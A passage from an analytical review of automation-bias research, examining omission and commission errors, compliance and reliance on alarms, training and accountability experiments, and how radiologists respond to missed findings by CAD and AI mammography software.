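The prescribing experiment varied task difficulty in two ways. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other relevant facts, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some simple scenarios, students were interrupted while reading drug information and had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose before continuing.

Neither interruptions nor complexity significantly affected the errors students made when alerts were wrong. Omission error rates were 79.2% in simple scenarios, 79.3% in interrupted ones and 75.0% in complex ones. Commission error rates were 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2%, respectively. Complexity had a significant effect only without alerts, when students left out the safe medicine in 12.5% of complex scenarios and 3.3% of simple ones.

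The interruptions were probably too mild to be a good test, because the half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen and students could easily see where they had stopped. Complexity is a better test because students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, as Lyell and colleagues report. All of the four main explanations except deference to authority predict more errors under a higher load, but neither omission nor commission errors increased.

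The students could take more time to handle the extra load. The median complex scenario took 5 minutes 25 seconds, about twice as long as the median simple one. Students opened the entries relevant to each error about as often in both. When they used the references, they spent 33.6% of their time reading them in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives about a minute of reading in either case, but in complex scenarios that minute had to cover more medicines. A pilot with the same increase in load would also have to keep up with a task that can't wait.

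Students in the Berlin simulation did check less when faults were more complex. Manzey and colleagues found that they opened 97.6% of the necessary information for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The decline was mostly among students whose aid would carry out the repair for them. Most of these students still opened the necessary readings for complex faults, but they tended to skip the adjustments needed to distinguish between two possible causes. People may therefore keep doing the easy part of a check and skip the harder part. If so, counting opened readings would overestimate how well they checked.

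In a separate 2018 analysis of the prescribing experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who made omission errors experienced significantly lower cognitive load than those who did not. If overload had caused the errors, their load should have been higher. Lyell and colleagues interpret the lower load as a sign that these students put less mental effort into the task and used the alerts in place of checking.

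The causation could also run the other way, with the omission error partly causing the lower load. Overlooking a dangerous medicine spares a student the effort of working out why it is dangerous and what to do about it. To separate the two directions, an experimenter would have to measure effort before the student reached the dangerous medicine.

The same analysis found no difference in load between students who made commission errors and those who avoided them. One possible reason is that an alert makes every student stop and make a decision, right or wrong, while nothing forces a student to think about a medicine the software did not flag. That would fit the log, in which students looked up flagged medicines much more often than unflagged ones. But a significant result for one error and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that load affects them differently. The researchers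 would have to compare the two associations directly, preferably in scenarios where students could make only one of the errors.

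## Responding to silence and responding to alarms

The students in the prescribing experiment looked up flagged medicines far more often than unflagged ones, so they may have had different attitudes to the software's alerts and its silence. In the early 2000s, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer proposed that people depend on warning systems in two ways. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is refraining from action while it is silent.

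Too much reliance produces omission errors, because a person who treats silence as proof that all is well will miss whatever the aid misses, while too much compliance produces commission errors, because a person who acts on every alert will also act on the false ones. Johnson, in *Type of automation failure*, likewise matches aid misses with omission errors and aid false alarms with commission errors. If people judge alerts and silence separately, more false alarms should change only their compliance, and more misses should change only their reliance.

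Neither response is a mistake in itself. To tell whether people comply or rely too much, we need to know how much they should.

### What an ideal operator would do

Signal detection theory gives an answer when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a clinician sees a faint shadow on a scan. Let *L* be the probability of seeing such a shadow if there is a problem, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The higher *L* is, the more strongly the shadow points to a problem.

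The clinician should respond when the expected benefit of responding is greater than that of doing nothing. This happens when the odds of a problem, given the shadow, are greater than

*K* = (value of correctly doing nothing + cost of a needless response) / (value of catching a problem + cost of missing one).

By Bayes' theorem, those odds are *L* times the odds before she saw the shadow. She should therefore respond when *L* is greater than the threshold

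*β* = *K* × P(no problem) / P(problem).

An aid changes the two probabilities. A problem is more likely after an alert and less likely after silence, so an ideal operator lowers the threshold after an alert and raises it after silence.

Suppose 10% of cases contain a problem and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so *K* is 1. Aid A reports 90% of problems and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. In 1,000 cases, it gives 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, and it stays silent in 10 cases with a problem and 855 without one. Aid B reports 97% of problems but gives a false alarm in 20% of the other cases.

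| | No aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem after an alert | 10% | 67% | 35% |
| Chance of a problem after silence | 10% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Threshold after an alert | 9 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Threshold after silence | 9 | 86 | 240 |

(The figures for no aid are the same in both rows because there is neither an alert nor a silence to learn from.)

An operator who switches from A to B should demand almost four times as much evidence before acting on an alert, and almost three times as much before acting during silence. Her compliance should therefore fall and her reliance should rise, even if she has no bias. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) gives the general rule that compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right.

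Changing the relative harm of misses and needless responses has a different effect, because it moves both thresholds in the same direction. If missing a problem were 20 times as bad as responding needlessly, every threshold in the table would fall to a twentieth of its value. The operator would then comply more and rely less, whichever aid she had.

Even an ideal operator makes both errors. Suppose readings average two standard deviations higher when there is a problem than when there isn't, and the operator's own mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. With the thresholds above, she would make the following errors.

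| | No aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems missed when the aid is silent | 54% | 89% | 96% |
| Share of false alarms followed | 2% | 26% | 10% |
| All errors in 1,000 cases | 70 | 29 | 44 |

(Without an aid, the first two figures are her ordinary rates of missed problems and needless responses.)

Omission and commission errors are both far more common with Aid A than in the no-aid column, although the operator has weighed everything correctly and makes fewer than half as many errors overall as without an aid. A no-aid control can therefore show that the aid caused these errors, but not that people were wrong to depend on it.

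This defence applies to mammograms and other ambiguous images, but not to the flight task, where a student who looked at a gauge had no ambiguous evidence to weigh.

### Aids that make only one kind of fault

If an aid gives false alarms but never misses a problem, an ideal operator should hesitate over its alerts but still ignore the gauges while the aid is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students, who tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to work out the gauge's value, compare it with a stated range, and press a key if it fell outside.

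Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that gave spoken alerts. The third group's aid reported every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of fault to expect, and the screen flashed after each trial to show whether they had responded correctly.

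| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure the aid reported | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Share of false alarms followed | – | – | 35% | – |
| Share of unreported failures missed | – | – | – | 5% |

(The response time for students without an aid is for the corresponding trials. The report prints the first two tracking figures the other way round, but it also says that the perfect aid seemed to improve tracking, so they are almost certainly swapped.)

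Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid did. Their tracking was worse, which is what we would expect if they were watching the gauge. Misses therefore seem to have reduced reliance but not compliance.

False alarms seem to have damaged students' responses to both silence and alarms. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alert as students with the perfect aid, and they tracked the target worst of all, even before any alert had sounded. On trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent, they tracked worse than the perfect-aid group by almost two standard deviations. An ideal operator would not have checked the gauge during those silences, because their aid never missed a failure.

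But students may have looked at the gauge to prepare for the next alert. The aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, and only 40 of those alerts were right. At the start of a trial, a student could expect an alert within seconds and knew she would have to read a difficult gauge to judge it. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and point out that these students took more time to decide, not less. That doesn't rule out the explanation, since someone who has to judge every alert will take longer, even after looking in advance, than someone who can just press the key.

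Students' responses to the aid's silence also show little sign of reduced reliance. When the aid was silent and nothing was wrong, students with the false-alarm aid correctly did nothing 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid. The false-alarm aid did worsen students' tracking.

The experiment also provides less evidence about omission and commission errors than about reliance and compliance. Students whose aid gave only false alarms had no unreported failures to miss, and those whose aid only missed failures had no false alarms to follow. Omission errors were also rare, with fewer than two per student from the 32 missed failures, because the aid missed failures so often that students learned to look for them themselves.

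### Where pilots looked

Two earlier drone simulations gave similar results. According to Dixon and colleagues, pilots in Dixon and Wickens (2006) searched for ground targets while an alarm monitored four system gauges. Misses affected only reliance, while false alarms seemed to affect both responses, although the evidence for their effect on reliance was statistically weak. Dixon and Wickens concluded at the time that the two responses were relatively independent, an interpretation that favors independence more than Dixon and colleagues' later reading of the data does.

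Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. This is the drone experiment that Onnasch and colleagues describe, and its 39 student pilots also included a group whose alarm was prone to false alarms.

| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
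| Seconds from alert to first look at the gauges, under high workload | – | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Misses again did not reduce compliance, since pilots with a miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges as quickly as those with a perfect one. False alarms delayed the first look by more than 11 seconds and added about seven more seconds before pilots responded. Wickens and colleagues infer that pilots used those additional seconds to check that the alert was true.

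Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm looked at the gauges twice as much as pilots with the perfect one, so they seemed to rely on it less. But their alarm also missed one of the ten failures, in addition to giving three false alarms, so they had some reason to watch the gauges even when it was silent. The students' gauge experiment doesn't have this problem, because its false-alarm aid missed nothing.

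The alarm had reported nearly all the failures missed by the pilots with the 42% detection rate, so most of their misses were not omission errors. These pilots had received too many false alarms and were slow to respond to the true ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. An experimenter who counted every missed failure as an omission error would wrongly conclude that false alarms had made pilots depend too much on the aid's silence.

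### Keeping the value of silence constant

Wiczorek and colleagues avoided the problem of previewing by showing people the aid's answer before every decision. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images shown for two seconds each, and half the images contained it. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the target was present or a green cue that it was absent. Students gained ten points for a correct response and lost ten for a wrong one. Students also completed some trials without cues, and Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance and reliance as the change in each student's threshold from those trials.

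Green cues were right 90% of the time for both groups of students, while red cues were right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. An ideal operator would give the green cues the same weight in both groups. Yet students showed reliance on the green cues only when red cues were right 95% of the time. The difference in reliance was over one standard deviation, judging from the published test.

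For the other two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, and green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. The difference in green-cue accuracy had no detectable effect on compliance. With about 15 students per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the pattern matches the earlier experiments, in which false alarms affected both responses and misses affected only one.

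The result counts against the idea that people form a single estimate of how accurate the aid is. When 75% of one colour's cues and 90% of the other's were right, the aid was right about 81% of the time overall, whichever colour was less accurate. The better aids were right about 92% of the time. A student who tracked only overall accuracy should therefore have changed her compliance and reliance by similar amounts in the two comparisons.

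One explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses because a false alarm interrupts them. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people therefore come to see a false-alarm-prone aid as generally faulty. But Wiczorek and colleagues made both cues visible and told students after each trial whether they had been right, so false alarms and misses should have been equally easy to notice. The researchers acknowledge that the students may still have paid more attention to the red cues.

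They also suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them stop relying on silence. This resembles the preference for action found in the nuclear scenario. But fear of misses alone can't explain the result, because it should lower reliance by a similar amount whether red cues are right 75% or 95% of the time. For the explanation to work, some general distrust must also spread from alerts to silence.

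Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey as evidence that reliance is fragile. Compliance fell by about 25% when the share of correct alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by about the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. But an ideal operator's thresholds depend on odds, and the two drops are similar when expressed as odds. The odds that an alert is right fell from 9 to 2.3, and the odds that silence is right fell from 49 to 13.3. Both fell to a little over a quarter of their original value, so on that scale reliance was no more fragile than compliance.

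### Does trust explain both responses?

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found a cleaner separation between compliance and reliance. Eighty-eight people did a simulated flight task while a signalling system, prone to either false alarms or misses, supported a secondary task. Each participant used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

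In this double dissociation, each kind of fault lowered a different response, which a single underlying level of trust can't easily explain. The result also conflicts with the finding that false alarms reduce reliance. Differences in measures may explain part of the disagreement, since Dixon's students showed the effect in their tracking but not in how often they agreed with silence. They can't explain all of it, because Wiczorek and colleagues found the effect in people's decisions.

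Chancey and Handley also tested whether trust linked the aid's faults to people's behaviour. Participants rated the system's performance (how well it worked), process (how it worked) and purpose (what it was for). Trust linked false alarms to compliance, but the analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not link misses to reliance.

Chancey and Handley argue that trust matters only when people face an obvious choice and something is at risk. An alert presents such a choice, but silence usually doesn't. On this view, a person who has seen the aid miss problems checks the gauges more often without first deciding that the aid is untrustworthy. Their account is closer than most alarm experiments to the idea that omission errors depend on attention and commission errors on judgement.

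The detailed results show a less complete separation. When the risk was high, ratings of the system's process linked the false-alarm rate to reliance, although the false-alarm rate had no significant overall effect on reliance. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports a chain in which false alarms changed ratings of performance, then the other kinds of trust, and finally both responses. Participants rated the system as a whole, so someone who trusted its alerts but not its silence had no obvious way to express this. The ratings could therefore have missed a kind of trust that affects reliance.

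A drone experiment by Jackson, Sato and colleagues (February 2026), *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. It gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid prone to either misses or false alarms, and made the two kinds of fault equally noticeable. Both reduced trust by similar amounts, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance with the false-alarm-prone aid.

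If trust fell equally in both cases, trust level can't explain why behaviour differed in opposite directions. The result also makes it unlikely that people respond differently to the two faults only because false alarms are easier to notice. It doesn't settle whether false alarms reduce reliance, because it compares two unreliable aids. Both faults could have reduced reliance, with misses reducing it more.

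Other evidence suggests that how much people say they trust an aid is a weak guide to how much they depend on it. In their review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that the correlation between the two across people was quite low on average.

Distrust can still spread from one machine to another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, although it was perfectly reliable. This resembles the result for Foroughi's three displays, so people who judge an aid's alerts separately from its silence may still fail to judge each device separately. Their behaviour could reflect both a general distrust and a separate judgement about alerts.

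### Why two thresholds need not mean two causes

Some researchers have gone further and concluded that compliance and reliance come from separate psychological processes. In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. Both faults reduced compliance and reliance, but false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

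Rice used state-trace analysis, which plots compliance against reliance for every condition. If a single level of trust determines both, and neither falls as trust rises, all the points should lie on one rising curve. If they don't, at least two quantities must be involved. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models in a similar search task and concluded that only a multiple-process theory could explain the results.

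The smaller effects in Rice's experiment don't necessarily show distrust spreading from one response to the other. If Aid A reported only 50% of problems instead of 90%, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance of a problem after an alert would fall from 67% to 53%, so even an ideal operator would comply less. False alarms affect the value of silence less. Raising Aid A's false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of a problem after silence only from 1.2% to 1.4%. To show that such an effect is irrational, an experimenter has to keep the accuracy of the other cue constant, as Wiczorek and colleagues did.

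The main effects rule out a single level of trust as the only influence on behaviour, but an ideal operator would also fail the single-curve test. When she switches from Aid A to Aid B, her compliance falls while her reliance rises, so the two points can't lie on a rising curve, even though she is applying one rule to two facts about the aid. The analysis shows that two quantities are involved, and these may be how often alerts are right and how often silence is right. Dixon and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, noting that a single dissociation isn't enough to reject a single process.

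To look for separate causes, researchers need to distinguish the weight that the aid's accuracy justifies from any extra weight people give it. Aid A's alert multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and its silence divides them by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. Suppose that a person raises each of these numbers to a power *w*. An ideal operator has a *w* of 1, and a person who gives the aid too much weight has a *w* above 1. A general tendency to overweight the aid would produce the same *w* for alerts and silence, while separate tendencies would require a different *w* for each.

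Even a single *w* can produce an apparent dissociation. With a *w* of 1.5, the operator in the earlier example follows 53% of Aid A's false alarms instead of 26%, and misses 96% of unreported problems instead of 89%. Her commission errors double, while her omission errors hardly change because they were already close to their maximum. A small experiment would probably detect only the first increase, and the experimenter might conclude that the two errors have different causes.

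A better test would estimate *w* separately for alerts and for silence in the same people, using an aid that makes both kinds of fault. The experimenter would keep the accuracy of both signals constant and change something about the person's situation, such as workload. If the two weights always moved together, one tendency could explain them. A double dissociation, in which one change affects only the weight for alerts and another affects only the weight for silence, would be much better evidence for separate causes.

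McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found something like the first half of this pattern. When their workload was higher, people complied more with an aid's alerts, but their reliance on its silence did not change. This is hard to explain as sensible adjustment, because an ideal operator whose own evidence got worse under load would depend more on both alerts and silence. Showing the second half would require a change that increases reliance on silence without increasing compliance with alerts, while the aid stays the same.

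## Training, accountability and a second crew member

Experimenters can also test whether omission and commission errors decrease together by keeping the aid the same and changing its users' situation. They can warn users about the aid's faults, hold them accountable for their decisions or give them a partner.

### The student crew experiment

Skitka and her colleagues tested training, an on-screen reminder and a second crew member together, using four trials of the flight task. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives, as in the earlier student experiment.

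As in the earlier experiment, the experimenters told all the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable. They told one group that they could check its directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. They also required the third group to check every directive, but added that people tend to depend too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid each. To avoid omission errors, they advised students to keep watching the instruments when the aid was silent. For half of all the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

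Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and neither training, the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect on them. Commission errors averaged 3.25, and only training affected them.

| Training | Mean commission errors (out of six) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Told they must check, with both errors explained | 2.59 | 1.72 |

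The first group had the usual instructions, and its average was close to the 3.92 in the earlier experiment. So the third group's better result was not just due to an unusually careless comparison group. Crews in the third group still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

A 1998 conference abstract from the same researchers reports the opposite, that this training reduced omission errors. This is probably a mistake, because the report to NASA gives averages for commission errors in each training group, and the journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also states that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

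The strength of the evidence is harder to determine. The report to NASA gives the effect of training as F(2, 72) = 12.80. F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and chance would produce a value that high about once in 50,000 experiments. But the averages and standard deviations in the table, with 32 crews in each group, give an F of only about 3.8, which chance would produce about three times in 100. Both values could be right only if the other factors explained more than three-quarters of the variation inside the training groups, but Skitka reports that none of them had an effect.

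The smaller value makes it less clear which part of the training worked. Skitka reports that the third group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the others. If the standard deviations are right, two groups must differ by about 1.1 errors to be significantly different on the test she used, which allows for the number of pairs compared. The first and third groups differ by 1.25 errors, but the second and third differ by only 0.72. The experiment therefore supports training that combines a firm instruction to check with an explanation, but it does not show that the explanation added anything to the instruction.

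The instruction alone had no detectable effect. Students may have ignored it and made errors because they still skipped checks, or they may have obeyed it but discounted what they saw or failed to take it in. Nobody recorded where the students looked, so it is unclear which happened. Commission errors varied most in the second group, as they would if only some students followed the instruction, but the difference in spread is small enough to be due to chance.

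### What a second person should have added

Skitka had reasons to expect a second person to help and reasons to expect the opposite. Two people have twice as many chances to notice a gauge in the red. The presence of others also tends to strengthen whatever people are already inclined to do, which would help if they are inclined to keep watch. But people often make less effort in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

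If the co-pilot watched as carefully as the pilot, and their lapses were unrelated, a pair would miss an event only when both members missed it. For the average across all crews to be 1.85 missed events, students flying alone would then have to miss about 2.6 of the six events and pairs about 1.1. That gap is about four times its standard error, so Skitka's analysis would almost certainly have detected it. The same reasoning for commission errors gives about 3.9 for students alone and 2.6 for pairs, a difference she would also very probably have detected.

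The second crew member did not work as an independent check on omission or commission errors. A smaller benefit remains possible, because the experiment could have missed a difference of about half an error in either direction.

The multiplication problems may partly explain this result, since they gave co-pilots a task besides watching. The pilot could also press a button before the co-pilot had compared the directive with the gauge. Co-pilots may also have caught some events while pilots looked less because they knew someone else was watching. All three explanations involve attention, but the result is also consistent with deference to authority, because two people who both respect the aid will both follow it.

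Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem among professional pilots in a parallel simulator experiment run by NASA's Ames Research Center. Every crew in that experiment had two members, so it shows that a second pilot does not eliminate omission and commission errors. It can't show whether a second pilot makes them less common, because no pilots flew alone for comparison.

In the student experiment, having a partner had no detectable effect on omission or commission errors, so it gives no evidence that the two have different causes. It isn't evidence of a shared cause either, because a manipulation too weak to matter would also leave both errors unchanged.

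### Did training really affect only one error?

Training seems more informative because it reduced commission errors and not omission errors. However, the researchers analyzed the two types of error separately. To show that training affected them differently, they would have had to test whether commission errors fell more than omission errors.

Skitka doesn't give the average number of omission errors for each training group, so we can't test whether training affected commission errors more than omission errors. We can only work out what such a test would need. Commission errors fell by 1.25 between the first and third groups, with a standard error of about 0.42. The standard error for the change in omission errors would be about 0.45. If the two kinds of error are unrelated across crews, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.62. If omission errors didn't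 change, that difference would be 1.25, which is just over two standard errors and barely significant. If they fell by only 0.3, it would be 0.95, which is not significant.

A positive correlation between the errors would make the test more sensitive. With a correlation of .5, the standard error would be about 0.44. The difference would then still be significant if omission errors had fallen by 0.3, but not if they had fallen by 0.5. The result depends on averages and a correlation that the report does not give.

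It also isn't obvious how large a fall in omission errors would count as "the same effect". Suppose crews with the usual training missed an average of 2.2 of the six unannounced events. The table shows three ways the third kind of training could have affected both errors equally. For each, it gives the rough chance that a comparison of two groups of 32 crews would have detected the fall in omission errors.

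| What training changes equally for both errors | Omission errors fall from 2.2 to | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| The number of errors | 0.95 | 78% |
| The odds of making an error | 1.2 | 59% |
| The percentage of errors avoided | 1.5 | 34% |

If training prevents about a third of both omission and commission errors, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect on omission errors. It would probably miss that effect, even though the training works equally well on both types of error.

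The choice of scale would matter even in a much larger experiment. In the last row of the table, training seems to have had a stronger effect on commission errors in absolute terms, since they fall by 1.25 and omission errors by about 0.7, but both fall by the same percentage. Because omission errors were almost certainly rarer than commission errors in every training group, some change of scale could make any two falls equal. A dissociation holds under every such change only if training leaves omission errors unchanged or makes them more common.

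Low error rates are a further difficulty, because participants who made no omission errors had no room to improve. According to Skitka's report, 51% of participants made at least one omission error, which would mean nearly half made none, but this figure is probably wrong. The report also says that fewer than 30% made three or more. With an average of 1.85, these two shares would require a standard deviation of at least 2.07, but the reported value is 1.81. The numbers are all consistent if 51% made at least *two* omission errors, in which case roughly a third made none.

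The lack of room to improve would weaken the apparent effect of training on omission errors but not hide it. Suppose training prevented one error of each kind in every crew that would otherwise have made one. Omission errors would fall by an average of about 0.67 per crew. Commission errors would fall by about 0.8 or slightly more, since almost 80% of participants made at least two. The lack of room to improve is therefore a smaller problem here than the number of crews.

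Imprecise measurement does not explain the dissociation well either. With six opportunities for each type of error, one lapse changes a crew's error rate by 17 percentage points. The standard Kuder–Richardson 21 formula estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between crews. Applied to Skitka's averages and standard deviations, it gives about 73% for omission errors and 69% for commission errors. Both scores are noisy, but the experiment measured omission errors at least as precisely as commission errors.

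### What a real dissociation would mean

Even if training did affect only commission errors, the advice may have been easier to follow for those errors than for omissions. A student gets a reminder to check directives whenever one appears, but when the aid is silent she has to remember on her own to watch the gauges, throughout the session and while tracking a moving target. A single habit of leaving the work to the aid could therefore cause both errors, but be easier to interrupt when the aid gives a directive.

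The "Verify" prompt is some evidence against this explanation. If students needed only a timely reminder, the prompt should have reduced commission errors, because it appeared beside every directive. It had no detectable effect. Students may have stopped noticing a word that appeared with every directive, most of which were right. Or perhaps a reminder helps only people who already believe they are likely to make the error, but then the prompt should have worked better in the third training group, and Skitka reports no such pattern.

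The researchers also aimed more of their measures at commission errors than at omission errors. The instruction that students must check and the word "Verify" concerned only what to do with a directive. If either had reduced only commission errors, this would have shown that people can follow a specific instruction, but very little about what causes the errors. Of these measures, only the third kind of training gave advice about both errors, so only it could have provided a fair comparison.

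This result and Bahner's, in which students who had experienced the aid's misses in training made fewer omission errors but about as many commission errors, do not establish a double dissociation, because they come from different tasks. The flight task and the life-support simulation differ in how hard it is to check a directive and how long people have to notice a fault. A single tendency could therefore affect commission errors more readily in one task and omission errors more readily in the other. A proper test would give each kind of training to a different group in the same task and include a group that had neither.

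### Holding people accountable

People are accountable when they expect to justify what they do to someone else. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins notes that most of the research concerns people dealing with other people, not with automation. That research suggests accountability can reduce some biases and lead people to think in more complex ways. It might therefore reduce omission errors by making people check more often, and commission errors by making them check more or weigh the evidence better.

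Wilkins lists a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among the studies in which accountability improved performance. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in AI-based hiring, making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias in flight simulations. Both responsibilities are broad, so a student who must answer for her overall performance has a reason to watch the gauges when the aid is silent and to question its directives.

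This makes accountability a useful remedy but a poor way to separate the accounts. If both errors fall, a single habit may have weakened, or people may have tried harder at two unrelated things. Narrowing the accountability would not help. If experimenters held one group accountable for catching unannounced events and another for catching wrong directives, each group would probably improve most on its own task, but people could focus their effort this way whether the errors had one cause or two.

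Airline pilots responded differently from the people in that experiment. In the glass-cockpit study with the false engine fire, making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation also made fewer errors and checked the automation against other cues more often. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar relation in two groups of people.

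Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, which may explain the difference. Telling them that they will have to justify a simulated flight may add little to a habit that some have and others lack. Students in a laboratory usually have no such habit, so the same instruction could change their behaviour more. The assigned accountability may also have had an effect on pilots that the study was too small to detect.

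The relation with felt accountability is weaker evidence of a cause, because the experimenters did not decide which pilots would feel accountable. A conscientious pilot may both check more and feel more responsible, without either causing the other. A pilot who has just checked carefully may also find it easier to say that she felt accountable. The researchers also found the relation after their planned comparison had failed. There are usually several ways to divide the participants at that point, and some will show a difference by chance.

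Still, the pilots' additional checking suggests that those who felt accountable may have made fewer errors because they looked at more of the other cues. If so, at least some of the errors came from not checking those cues. Reduced attention and the general shortcut both predict this. Deference to authority makes a less clear prediction, because following an approved system is often easy to justify. A pilot who expects to be questioned may think harder about whether the aid is right, or may decide that nobody will blame her for doing what it recommended.

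Experimenters could separate these possibilities by varying when people learn they are accountable. One group would learn before the aid gives its advice, and another only after opening all the relevant readings, with no chance to look again. If accountability works just by making people look, it should reduce commission errors only in the first group. If it also changes how they weigh what they have seen, the second group should make fewer commission errors than people who are never told they are accountable.

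## Missed findings and false prompts with AI image readers and language models

In the flight task, the aid's panel stayed blank when the aid missed a problem. Similarly, some AI systems for reading medical images mark only suspicious areas. Others give every image a score or category, so an image with a missed cancer appears with a label that means "normal".

A radiologist who misses a cancer because the software left it unmarked makes an omission error. If she instead accepts the software's "normal" label, she makes a commission error, though the patient, the image and the outcome can be the same.

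### Silence and an explicit all-clear

Some accounts instead define the two errors by their outcome. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a trade-press report on a 2023 experiment, describes diagnosing a normal mammogram as malignant as an error of commission, and diagnosing a malignant one as normal as an error of omission. But the software in that experiment gave every mammogram a category, so a radiologist who accepted a category that was too low would make an "omission" error by following advice. Assuming that omission errors come from a failure to look would overlook anchoring and deference to authority, both of which could make a radiologist accept the software's category.

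| What the software shows for a cancer it has missed | Error if the reader misses it too | How the reader may have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| No mark anywhere | Omission | Searched less, or took the blank image as a sign that nothing was there |
| A mark in the wrong place | Omission | Searched less, took the unmarked area as clear, or stopped searching after judging the mark |
| A score or category that means "normal" | Commission | Skipped the check, looked without seeing, or saw something suspicious and sided with the software |

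A mark in the wrong place can also hide a reader's error. If the reader overlooks the cancer but recalls the patient because of the mark, a study that counts only recalls will record a correct decision.

An unmarked image and the word "normal" carry the same information for a reader who knows how the software works. An experimenter could therefore show two groups the same cases, leaving the images unmarked for one group and labeling them "normal" for the other, and track the readers' eyes. If the second group missed more cancers while looking at them just as much, the label must have changed how they weighed what they saw. If both groups missed equally many, readers may already interpret an unmarked image as normal, or they may be failing to look in either case.

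### Cancers that older software left unmarked

Mammogram readers used computer-aided detection (CAD) software long before current AI systems. In a British trial, 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and it did not significantly change the average number of cancers they recalled. But CAD missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how its misses affected readers.

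For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 new cases. Thirty contained cancer, and in 20 of those CAD had placed no marks or marked the wrong area. Twenty readers from the earlier trial, using CAD, recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers recalled significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that CAD had not marked correctly.

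The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain why the CAD group did worse.

The readers with CAD had also used it in the trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and the researchers deliberately made this change hard to notice. The readers may have relied on CAD as much as its performance in the trial justified, in which case their errors would be a reasonable response to out-of-date experience.

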